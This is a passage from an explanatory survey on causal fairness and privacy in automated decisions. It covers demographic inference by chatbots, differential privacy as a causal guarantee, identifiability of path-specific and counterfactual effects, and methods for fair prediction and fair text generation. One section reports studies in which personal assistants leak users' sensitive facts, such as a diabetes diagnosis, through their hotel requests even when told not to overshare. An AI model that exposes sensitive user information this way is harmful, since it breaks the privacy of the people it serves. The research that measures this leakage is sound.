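Other researchers look for sensitive facts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100 per cent accuracy in conversations that the users began by introducing themselves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that read age, gender, education and social status from the activity of Llama 2 with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversations did about as well. High accuracy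 therefore does not show that a model has formed an internal representation of its user, and even a model with one might not use it.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied both the inference and the use of demographic information. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, added a question such as what salary to ask for, and compared the answers of three models. The largest average gap in recommended salary between any two demographic groups was $883, whereas recommendations after different conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Conversation topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did.

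The models were also poor at identifying users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven characteristics, gender and proficiency in English. The models in the study therefore probably did not work out who the user was and then adjust their advice. They more likely responded to topics that some groups raise more often than others. A judge might accept that a conversation about job hunting affects salary advice, but would find it harder to accept that a conversation about travel does.

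A personal assistant raises the opposite problem, because it knows sensitive facts legitimately but may reveal them to others by acting on them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant requests a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and a colleague who handles the booking can guess that the user has diabetes.

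Huang and colleagues tested five assistants on routine messages about travel, meals and meetings, none of which required the sensitive fact. Another language model read each reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender. To isolate the effect of the sensitive records, the researchers took the rate of correct guesses when the assistant's memory contained them and subtracted the rate when it did not. The table shows how often at least one of five replies revealed the fact, with and without an instruction not to overshare.

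| Assistant | Stated, no instruction | Stated, with instruction | Inferred, no instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The instruction almost entirely stopped most of the assistants from stating the fact, but it did much less to stop them from using it. Deleting the name of the condition from GPT-6.1-Sol's records also made almost no difference, because the remaining details still shaped its requests. The rates overstate the risk from a single message because they are based on the worst of five replies and assume a reader who is trying to guess the fact. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the facts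 that a task requires, which goes back to limiting what a system knows, or having a second model remove the clues from each reply. They have not tested either remedy.

### Differential privacy as a limit on effects

Differential privacy is a well-known mathematical guarantee for programs that publish results from many people's records. It is easy to mistake for a limit on what anyone can infer. A program A that adds randomness to its results is differentially private if changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε:

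P(A(d₁, …, dᵢ, …, dₙ) = o) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d₁, …, dᵢ′, …, dₙ) = o)

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. (It has nothing to do with the association threshold above.) Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, prove that this is equivalent to a limit on the effect of an intervention:

P(O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)) ≤ e^ε · P(O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′))

Dᵢ is the record that person i supplies, and O is the published output. The inequality must hold for every possible population, including those with values that nobody actually has. Otherwise, a program that breaks the guarantee only when two people report such a value would go undetected, because changing one record at a time in the real population never produces two of them.

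As with the input nodes described earlier, an intervention on Dᵢ changes what the program receives, not the fact about the person.

Tschantz and colleagues illustrate the difference with Ada and her son Byron, who are deciding whether to take part in a survey about a genetic disease. To put numbers on the example, suppose they are the only two participants, Ada has a 10 per cent chance of having the disease, and Byron has it exactly when she does. The program counts the positive records and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors rarer than small ones. If e^ε is 2, the chance that the published number exceeds 2 is 12.5 per cent when the true count is 0, 25 per cent when it is 1 and 50 per cent when it is 2.

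| | Chance of a number above 2 if positive | Chance if negative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing Ada's record | 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| Changing Ada's record | 27.5% | 13.75% | 2 |
| Changing Ada's genes | 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| Changing Byron's genes | 27.5% | 13.75% | 2 |

If we observe that Ada's record is positive, we can infer that Byron's is too, so the true count is 2 instead of 0. Changing her record does not change his, so the count changes by only 1 and the ratio stays within the promised factor of 2. Changing Ada's genes before Byron's birth would change both records, but changing Byron's genes would change only his own record, because children do not cause their parents' genes.

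Tschantz and colleagues show that differential privacy needs to assume independent records only under the reading based on observation. Some researchers have concluded from examples like this that it always makes that assumption implicitly. If Byron's health were unrelated to Ada's, observing her record would also give a ratio of 2. The causal guarantee holds whether or not their health is related, because it concerns only how the program responds to a record.

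The causal guarantee may still be weaker than Ada wants. A published number above 2 raises the probability that she has the disease from 10 to 31 per cent. If she had stayed out of the survey, Byron's record alone could have raised it to 18 per cent. Differential privacy limits how much difference her own record makes, which is what she needs to know when deciding whether to take part. It does not guarantee that the survey will reveal nothing about her, and no useful survey could guarantee that to someone whose relatives might also take part.

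Differential privacy also does not restrict which facts a decision uses. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If its makers had trained it with differential privacy, no participant's photograph would have had much effect on the finished network. Anyone could still apply the network to a photograph of a participant or a stranger. A person who feared this would gain little by refusing to take part, and would have to persuade many others to refuse too.

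Similarly, a retailer could train its pregnancy predictor with differential privacy and then use it on every customer. Tschantz and colleagues extend the bound from records to any pair of variables, so a regulator could instead limit the effect of a "pregnant" entry on advertising. That would restrict the retailer that reads prescriptions but not the one that relies on vitamin and lotion purchases, because the latter's program has no such entry to change.

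## What can be concluded when the true model is unknown

Rerunning a decision program with one input changed shows how that input affects the decision. But nobody can observe how an applicant's life would have gone if their race or sex had been different, so claims about that depend on a causal model that may be wrong. Some of these claims depend on the model much more than others.

### Four kinds of question

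| Question | Example from Berkeley | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do the groups' results differ? | Men's and women's admission rates | Records that represent the people in question |
| Would setting a variable change the average result? | The admission rate if everyone applied to science | An experiment, or records of whatever affects both the variable and the result |
| How much of an effect runs along chosen paths? | The part of the effect of sex that runs through the department | The same for every mediator, plus an assumption that no experiment can check |
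| Would this person's result have been different? | Whether a rejected woman would have got in as a man | The equations, including how the background variables enter them |

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the term "cross-world independence" for the assumption that no experiment can check. At Berkeley, it means that among women with the same recorded facts, the department a woman chose does not help predict whether a given department would have admitted her as a man. An experimenter who could assign both sex and department would learn the average result of each combination, but could not observe the same applicant choosing a department as a woman and being considered for admission as a man.

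### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The entrance test described earlier shows why individual counterfactuals are the hardest case. Its equation was X = 50 + U − 8A, where A = 1 marks the group that loses eight points. Suppose that U is symmetric around zero, and consider a rival model in which U has the opposite sign for that group:

X = 50 + U if A = 0

X = 42 − U if A = 1

Because U is symmetric, 42 − U has the same distribution as 42 + U. Both models therefore predict the same scores in each group, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups. They differ on what the applicant with A = 1 who scored 47 would have scored in the other group.

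| Model | Her score | Her U | Her score if A had been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 = 42 + U | 5 | 55 |
| Rival | 47 = 42 − U | −5 | 45 |

If the pass mark is 50, the original model implies that she would have got a place without the penalty, while the rival implies that she would still have failed, and by a wider margin.

An analyst can reject the rival model only by knowing something about U, even though the model looks far-fetched because whatever raises scores in one group would have to lower them in the other. If U stood for hours of study, for example, the analyst could use records of study time to tell which model was right. Loftus and colleagues therefore recommend using hidden variables with a clear meaning, which later studies may be able to measure.

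### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects have the same problem. Suppose that earlier employers paid high salaries only to graduates, and that a new employer hires anyone with a degree or a high previous salary. Half of the women and 70 per cent of the men have degrees. In the graph, arrows run from sex to education, from education to salary, and from both education and salary to the decision.

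An auditor who accepts salary but not education as a legitimate basis for hiring wants to know the effect of sex on the decision that passes through education but not through salary. This is the effect of giving each woman the education she would have had as a man while leaving her salary as it is. She would then be hired if she would have had a degree as a woman, as a man, or both.

The records show how many women and men have degrees, but not which people would have had a degree if they had been the other sex. If every woman with a degree would also have had one as a man, the employer would hire 70 per cent of the women. If every woman without a degree would have had one as a man, it would hire all of them. The employer actually hires half, so the effect is between 20 and 50 percentage points, and no experiment can narrow that range.

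Education here is a "recanting witness". The name compares it to a witness who changes their story, because the calculation needs one value of education for the decision and another for salary. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this happens. A variable W is a recanting witness if

- the attribute affects W along a path that the analyst is studying;
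- W affects the outcome along a path that the analyst is studying;
- W also affects the outcome along a path that the analyst has excluded.

If the graph has no hidden common causes, a path-specific effect can be computed from experiments exactly when there is no such variable. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so nobody can compute how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be computed, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

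The problem also affects the earlier hiring example, in which sex affected a score through education, the employment gap and salary. Allowing salary creates a recanting witness unless education and the employment gap are also allowed. Three of the eight rows in that example's table of allowed variables have this problem, and they have definite numbers only because the equations were linear. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) points out that the graphical test is for models that leave the form of the equations open.

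An auditor who does not want to assume linear equations can often merge the paths that are hard to separate. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with two mediators, the earlier of which affects the later. If these are education and salary, the auditor can compute the direct effect, the effect through salary alone and the total effect through education, but not how education's effect divides between its two paths. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists the assumptions needed to compute the effect through salary alone when education is recorded, and these again include cross-world independence.

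### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome is a more common worry. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* shows that it is not always fatal. Suppose that sex affects the choice of department only through school subjects, which the university records, and that school subjects affect admission only through the department. If no hidden cause affects the choice of subjects, the chance of admission for someone whom the committee treats as sex a, but who chooses a department as sex a′, is

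Σ_l P(Y = 1 | a, l) · P(l | a′)

where l stands for the school subjects. A hidden cause of department and admission does no harm here. But a committee that looked at school subjects in their own right would break the assumption.

When no such variable is available, an analyst can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. This approach, called sensitivity analysis, goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply it to predictions of law students' grades:

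1. Build a predictor from the leftover parts of college grades and entrance scores, as with Fair Add. The predictor is counterfactually fair if those parts are unrelated to each other, as the model assumes.
2. Suppose that a hidden cause gives them a correlation of p, and refit the causal model on that basis.
3. Use the refitted model to work out each student's grades and scores under a different race, and give these to the predictor.
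4. Average the squared changes in the predictions. Repeat with other values of p.

Unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose sharply again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that small errors in the model caused the initial jump and that numerical problems caused the final rise. If so, only the slow growth is evidence about confounding. They found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, using employees' satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation to predict their health. Because this model had three correlations to vary, they used an algorithm to search for the most unfair combination within each limit.

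In both datasets, the fair predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. But unfairness was measured differently for the ordinary predictors, as the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's rather than the change in their own predictions when race changes. The analysis also allows hidden causes to link grades to test scores, but not to link race to either of them, so it leaves out the kind of confounding that people may worry about most.

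### Ranges instead of single numbers

An auditor can also report every value that fits the data. In the entrance test, suppose that U follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and has the same distribution in both groups. With a pass mark of 50, half of the people with A = 0 pass (p₀ = 0.5), and so do 21 per cent of those with A = 1 (p₁ = 0.21). The share of the A = 1 group who fail but would have passed with A = 0 must satisfy

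max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The share is therefore between 29 per cent (under the original model) and 50 per cent (under the rival). An auditor who assumes that belonging to the group never raises anyone's score can conclude that the share is 29 per cent.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, extend such bounds to direct and indirect effects. They estimate a range for the share of people a policy makes worse off, and narrow it by calculating the range among similar people before averaging. They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true shares, and on data from an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off areas. The outcome was adults' mental health, and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty.

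| Route | True share harmed (simulation) | Tightest bounds (simulation) | Estimated bounds (vouchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41% | 22–45% | 32–46% |
| Indirect | 22% | 18–80% | 4–94% |
| Total | 22% | 8–33% | 34–48% |

Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. The direct bounds nevertheless imply that the offer made about a third of the adults worse off through routes other than neighbourhood poverty, or at least 27 per cent after allowing for sampling error. The indirect bounds are too wide to be useful. The direct figures count even slight declines. They are also valid only if no hidden cause affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. The experiment could not guarantee this because it randomised the vouchers, not the neighbourhoods.

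*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) allows for hidden causes. Its algorithm generates many models that fit both the data and a chosen graph, computes the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. The paper applies the algorithm to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high.

For race, the spurious effect was between 23 and 28 percentage points. For sex it was between −13 and 15 points, and for age the range was more than 40 points wide, so even the direction of the effect can't be determined for either. The range for race is narrow because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction, and the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap of 25 points. Rho and colleagues obtained the graph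 from an algorithm that searches for graphs compatible with the data, supplemented by their own knowledge. On this graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, though they argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair.

### Several candidate graphs

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, so an analyst may reasonably doubt any single one. In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva proposed training a predictor to be approximately fair under several hand-built models at once. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes this as an optimisation problem with a relaxed fairness constraint.

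*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) uses many graphs to audit a predictor instead of training one. The auditor states what is known, for example that occupation cannot affect sex. An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit random resamples of the data, and the auditor calculates how many predictions would switch under each graph. The table shows the share of one classifier's negative predictions that become positive when the sensitive attribute A changes from 0 to 1. The data are artificial and also contain two features, X₁ and X₂.

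| What the auditor assumes | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| Neither feature affects A | 57.9% | 50–67% |
| A does not affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0–7% |
| A does not affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0–59% |

Ruling out one arrow, from A to X₁, changes the result from strong evidence of unfairness to high confidence that there is almost none. The narrow interval shows only that the remaining graphs give similar estimates. In the Adult census data, adding assumptions had the opposite effect. Valério and colleagues found no clear unfairness without any assumptions, but once they specified that age, race, sex and native country come before the other variables, they found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

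They also trained classifiers on the COMPAS records to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex come before a person's criminal record, then changed White defendants to Black. Between 27 and 42 per cent of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend switched, depending on the classifier. In the graph that Rho and colleagues used, race affects neither prior offences nor the current charge, so the predictions of a classifier that used only those two facts would not switch.

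The two papers audit different predictors, but they disagree about race because their graphs differ, and neither paper's intervals account for this disagreement. Rho and colleagues allow hidden causes but use a single graph for each attribute, whereas Valério and colleagues vary the graph but assume no hidden causes. Both choices are hard to defend for criminal records. Unequal policing gives race a causal path to a person's record, and the neighbourhood where a person was born may be linked to both their race and their record.

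### Records that leave people out

Many datasets contain only people selected by an earlier decision, such as applicants, people the police arrested or borrowers whose loans a bank approved. Loftus and colleagues discuss searches for drugs. To put numbers on their example, suppose that 10 per cent of people in each of two groups behave suspiciously. Half of these people carry drugs, as do 5 per cent of everyone else. The police stop everyone who behaves suspiciously, and in the second group they also stop a fifth of those who don't.

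| Per 100 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry drugs | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Stopped | 10 | 28 |
| Caught with drugs | 5 | 5.9 |
| Share of stops that find drugs | 50% | 21% |

The two groups carry drugs at the same rate, but someone who counted arrests would conclude that group 2 carries them more often, and someone who compared the success rates of stops would conclude that it carries them less often. The stop records alone cannot distinguish a world in which race affects drug use from one in which race and suspicious behaviour both affect who gets stopped. Stopping people at random would show which is true. Loan records can be misleading in the same way. If a bank sets stricter requirements for one group, the members it approves will repay more often, even if the groups as a whole are equally reliable.

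Selection also makes some counterfactuals hard to define. Fawkes and colleagues point out that most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades for a model to change. An analyst could consider only people who would have applied to law school as either sex, but nobody can tell who they are. The analyst could avoid this difficulty by imagining that an applicant's sex changes at the moment of applying, but then the grades should stay the same, and the analyst is only changing the value entered for sex.

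Fawkes and colleagues ask analysts who assume independent background variables to defend one of three claims: that the data cover the whole population, that selection was effectively random, or that the effects of selection on the groups happened to cancel out. The Adult data failed their test for selection problems. That failure undermines both counterfactual fairness and the path-specific effects that Nabi and Shpitser, among others, estimated from those data, because the usual guarantee that such effects can be computed no longer applies.

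### What an auditor may claim

| What the auditor knows | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|
| Who received which decision | How much the groups' results differ among the people recorded |
| How the software responds when run | Whether changing an entry changes the decision on a given file |
| A graph in which every common cause is recorded | Average effects and, given cross-world independence, the effects of paths without a recanting witness |
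| A graph that may lack some hidden causes | A range of effects, or how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse the verdict |
| Several plausible graphs | Conclusions that hold in all of them, and the arrows on which other conclusions depend |
| Average effects but not the equations | Bounds on the share of people whose result would change |
| The equations | What would have happened to a particular person |

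A plaintiff who says that she would have been accepted but for her race or sex needs the quantity in the last row, and bounds on it may not be enough. In the entrance test, 79 per cent of the A = 1 group fail, and between 29 and 50 per cent of the group fail but would have passed with A = 0. The chance that a randomly chosen member of the group who failed would have passed with A = 0 is therefore between 37 and 63 per cent. A court could not tell from the test results whether this was more likely than not, even if it had the results of everyone who ever took the test.

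## Building decision rules that block the forbidden paths, and what they cost

An auditor who is unsure of the causal model can report a range of effects, but a bank or college has to decide on every application. To build a rule that blocks forbidden paths, it must commit to a causal graph and a list of those paths. It can then restrict how it fits the rule, correct the rule's inputs, or penalise reliance on inputs that the rule should not use.

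### Fitting under a limit

Nabi and Shpitser impose their limits on the effect along forbidden paths while fitting the model. The analyst supplies past records D, a graph, the forbidden paths, a lower and an upper limit (ε₁ and ε₂), and a formula g that estimates the effect from the data. Ordinary fitting looks for the parameters α that make the records most probable. This method does the same but considers only parameters that keep the effect within the limits:

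maximise L(D; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(D) ≤ ε₂

L is the likelihood, which is the probability of the records under the model. The fitted model describes what Nabi and Shpitser call a "fair world", as close to the real world as the limits allow.

New applicants still come from the real world, and this causes difficulty. Nabi and Shpitser use only those facts about an applicant whose distribution is the same in both worlds, and average over the rest. Suppose that A is race, M is a person's prior convictions, C is their age and sex, and Y is reoffending. If the fitting has altered the models of both M and Y, the prediction for a new person is

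Σ_m E*[Y | A, m, C] · p*(m | A, C)

where the asterisks mark the fair world. The person's own convictions no longer affect the prediction.

Nabi and Shpitser tried the method on two datasets. In the COMPAS records they forbade only the direct path from race to reoffending. In the Adult census records they forbade the direct path from sex to income and every path through marital status. They measured effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, and required the forbidden effects to stay between 0.95 and 1.05.

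| Data | Effect without limits | Accuracy without limits | Accuracy with limits | Accuracy if the attribute is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.3 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| Adult | 3.16 | 82% | 72% | 82% |

Blocking the forbidden paths reduces accuracy slightly for COMPAS and substantially for Adult. The restricted Adult model predicts income from sex, age and nationality alone, because the fitting altered the models of marital status, education and work. About 76 per cent of people in these records earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would probably have been more accurate. Leaving sex out does not reduce accuracy, but it does not remove the effect that runs through marital status either. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) revisits the difficulty with new applicants, and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*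 (2024) also treats fairness as a limit on path effects.

The limit works only if the formula that estimates the effect is accurate. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong outcome model and required the effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted model appeared to comply, but when they checked it with a formula that does not need a correct outcome model, the effect was 3.07, so the restriction had not reduced it. They recommend using that kind of formula from the start, although it still needs correct models of the attribute and the mediator.

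If a hidden cause makes the forbidden effect impossible to compute, they suggest measuring that cause, bounding the effect, or limiting the joint effect of a larger set of paths that can be computed together. Limiting the joint effect works only if all the paths have effects in the same direction, since opposite effects could cancel. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes computable, calling it "redefining success".

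### Correcting the facts before prediction

An employer can also leave the predictor alone and correct what goes into it. The $4,000 added to each woman's salary in the earlier hiring example was a correction of this kind. Chiappa and Gillam's method extends the idea to models with less convenient equations:

1. Fit a model in which each affected fact depends on its causes and on a hidden variable of its own.
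2. Infer each applicant's hidden values from their file.
3. Recompute the affected facts with the sensitive attribute set to a reference value, but only along the unfair paths.
4. Give the corrected facts to the predictor.

The correction fails if the inferred hidden values still differ between groups, as the leftover part of law students' entrance scores did.

Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen's method, fairadapt, uses ranks instead. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes the method as working through the facts in causal order and preserving each person's rank among people with the same values for the causes of each fact. Suppose a woman earns $40,000, which is more than 80 per cent of women with her education and employment gap earn. If the same rank among comparable men corresponds to $47,000, the employer enters $47,000.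 For a woman with a lower rank, the correction might be only $2,000. If education also needs correcting, the employer corrects it first and then uses the new value to look up the salary.

The method assumes that someone who ranks high among women would rank equally high among men. No experiment can check this, for the same reason that none could distinguish the two models of the entrance test. The employer also has to use each applicant's sex, as with the $4,000 correction.

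### Penalising sensitivity

Correcting facts by group is awkward for an attribute such as age, which has many values. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, work with slopes instead, meaning how much the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. They need past records and a graph that marks each arrow into the outcome as allowed or forbidden. They first train a neural network without restrictions, then adjust a copy of it to minimise

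distance from the original predictions + λ₁ × (slopes along forbidden arrows) + λ₂ × (changes in slopes along allowed arrows)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the priorities. The last term is needed because a network prevented from using one variable will use its correlates instead. In a simulation where the outcome was −X + Z + W plus noise, Edström and colleagues penalised only the slope on X. That slope rose from −1 to 0 as intended, but the slopes on Z and W, which were correlated with X, fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because the network was using them as proxies for X.

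Sometimes no rule can meet both aims. Suppose that each prior offence raises the chance of reoffending by five percentage points for young people and two for older people. A rule that makes no direct use of age cannot reproduce both figures. Edström and colleagues prove that, when the forbidden path is a direct arrow from X and the allowed one comes from W, a rule that satisfies both requirements exists exactly when

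∂²E[Y | causes of Y] / ∂w ∂x = 0

The effect of W must not depend on X. This is a strong assumption, and the weights allow a compromise where it fails.

They tested the method on the COMPAS records, forbidding the direct arrows from race, sex and age while allowing prior offences and the degree of the charge. The figures are averages over 1,000 random resamples of the data.

| Rule | Accuracy | Sensitivity along forbidden arrows | Distortion of allowed arrows |
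|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both penalties, equal weights | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both penalties, more weight on forbidden arrows | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on forbidden arrows only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The restricted rules are about equally accurate, so the choice between them depends on how much distortion of the allowed arrows one will accept to remove the remaining forbidden effect.

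Slopes can mislead for attributes with only two recorded values. With equal weights, the slope was 0.02 for race and 0.01 for sex, but switching the recorded value changed the network's raw score by an average of 0.08 and 0.11. Edström and colleagues advise penalising that change directly if it is what matters. Their basic method also handles only direct arrows. To block a longer path, the analyst must predict a corrected version of a mediator and then use it in place of the real one.

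Unequal policing may have shaped the COMPAS records, so part of the accuracy lost in both experiments may be accuracy at predicting police behaviour.

### Why equal rates do not block the paths

Plečko and Bareinboim's Fair Prediction Theorem shows that a simpler rule, which requires equal average predictions for both groups and ignores the paths, almost never removes the effects along all of them. The theorem covers linear versions of the standard fairness model and the most accurate linear predictor that gives both groups the same average prediction. If the model's coefficients are drawn at random, the probability that this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is zero.

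A short calculation shows why. Let f be the most accurate linear predictor with no restriction, X the sensitive attribute (0 or 1), and Δ the gap between the groups' average predictions. Apart from a constant, the most accurate predictor without a gap is

f − ΔX

The weights on the confounders and mediators stay the same, so the indirect and spurious effects do too. The direct effect absorbs the whole correction. Suppose a lender's repayment score has the following effects, with signs chosen so that they add up to the gap:

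| Predictor | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Equal averages | −8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The lender used to add two points for membership of the favoured group and now deducts eight. The averages match because the other two effects still add five and three points (−8 + 5 + 3 = 0). Someone who thinks all three original effects unfair may welcome the deduction as compensation, but a court concerned with disparate treatment would see a larger direct effect than before. If the lender may not use X, fitting the rule changes the other weights until the indirect and spurious effects cancel. To bring each effect to zero, the lender has to restrict each one separately.

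### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Restricting the paths separately has a different drawback. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, proves that several causal criteria almost always lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning there is an alternative that every stakeholder would prefer. The result holds if the stakeholders' preferences are of a certain kind.

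Their example is a college that can admit half of its 100,000 imaginary applicants. A third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities (G = 1). The equations are:

opportunity ← 1 − G + U₁

preparation ← opportunity + U₂

test score ← 50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + 7 × U₃

chance of graduating = σ(preparation − 0.5 + 0.5 × admitted)

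The background variables follow bell curves around zero, "admitted" is 1 or 0, and σ is the function used earlier to turn numbers into probabilities. The college sees only applicants' race and test scores. Each stakeholder values admitting an applicant at

P(graduates if admitted | race, score) + λG

where λ is zero or more. Someone with λ = 0 cares only about graduation, and a higher λ means a stronger preference for diversity. The general theorem also covers other values, provided that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.

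These preferences imply that a good policy uses a separate cut-off for each group. If the college rejects someone and admits a lower-ranked member of the same group, swapping the two would please every stakeholder.

Now suppose the college forbids the path from race through opportunity to the test score and the decision, but allows effects that run through preparation. It requires applicants with the same race and score to have the same chance of admission, on average, if their race changes along the forbidden path. This turns admission into a lottery:

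1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Changing their race along the path could give them any test score, because chance events also affect scores.
2. Their chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum, so everyone in the other group has that chance too.
3. Any remaining applicant's chance must also equal an average over a group in which everyone has the same chance. All applicants therefore have a chance of one-half.

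The lottery admits about 16,700 applicants from the disadvantaged group and 33,300 others. Admitting the highest-scoring half of each group would admit the same number from each and produce more graduates. If the college then lowered the cut-off slightly for the disadvantaged group and raised it for the others, it could admit more disadvantaged applicants than the lottery does and still produce more graduates.

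Other criteria allow more than a lottery but usually still conflict with the cut-offs. *Counterfactual equalised odds*, for instance, requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has one free choice but two equations to satisfy. It can satisfy both only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such coincidences occur in a negligible share of all possible populations.

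Nilforoshan and colleagues concede that the lottery result has exceptions. If changing race shifted every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could comply by setting the groups' cut-offs that far apart. The eight-point entrance test is such a case, and its fair rule was not a lottery. The researchers expect real effects to vary more from person to person. The lottery result also fails under versions of the criterion that compare broader groups of applicants, although the resulting policies are usually still dominated. A less demanding criterion requires only that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated. Policies that meet it can avoid being dominated, but typically do not when the disadvantaged group has a lower graduation rate.

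Defenders of causal criteria have several replies. The proof concerns exact equality, but Nabi and Shpitser accept an effect within a band, and a college with some leeway may find cut-offs that comply. A policy can also be dominated by only a small margin, so the loss may be slight in cases less extreme than the lottery. Finally, the better policies in the example require a separate cut-off for each racial group, which American colleges have not been allowed to use since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

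A deeper reply is that the stakeholders care only about who gets in and who graduates. They don't include anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision through unequal test preparation, and such a person would not agree to the trade. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) adds that a decision-maker's goal can itself be unfair, so a policy may be unfair even if everyone who shares the goal agrees to it. It also finds that causal criteria can permit intuitively unfair policies when the sensitive attribute has no effect on the decision, which is a reason not to rely on those criteria alone.

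Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead include the preference for diversity in the goal and choose the policy with the best expected results. That still requires causal knowledge, but of the effects of admission rather than the effects of race. Their theorem is a good reason not to adopt a path restriction to help a disadvantaged group, but it gives little reason to reject the restriction to someone who values it for its own sake.

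### Generated text

A language model that writes about people raises a further problem because it may supply several causally related facts at once. Okanović and colleagues give the example of an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst takes each applicant's sex and age from US census data and asks a model to write a story that includes the applicant's education, employment status and salary. Sex should not directly affect employment or salary, but it is allowed to affect them through education. The model must therefore supply education and employment status, which are also causes of the salary it supplies.

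Their method, Causally Fair Generation, has five steps:

1. A language model picks out the facts that the request supplies or asks for.
2. The system fits a statistical model of those facts to survey data on the relevant population.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove and which variables to exempt. The system then adapts the population model with fairadapt.
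5. The system draws a set of facts from the adapted model and instructs the language model to write a story containing them. If the story gets a fact wrong, the system asks again.

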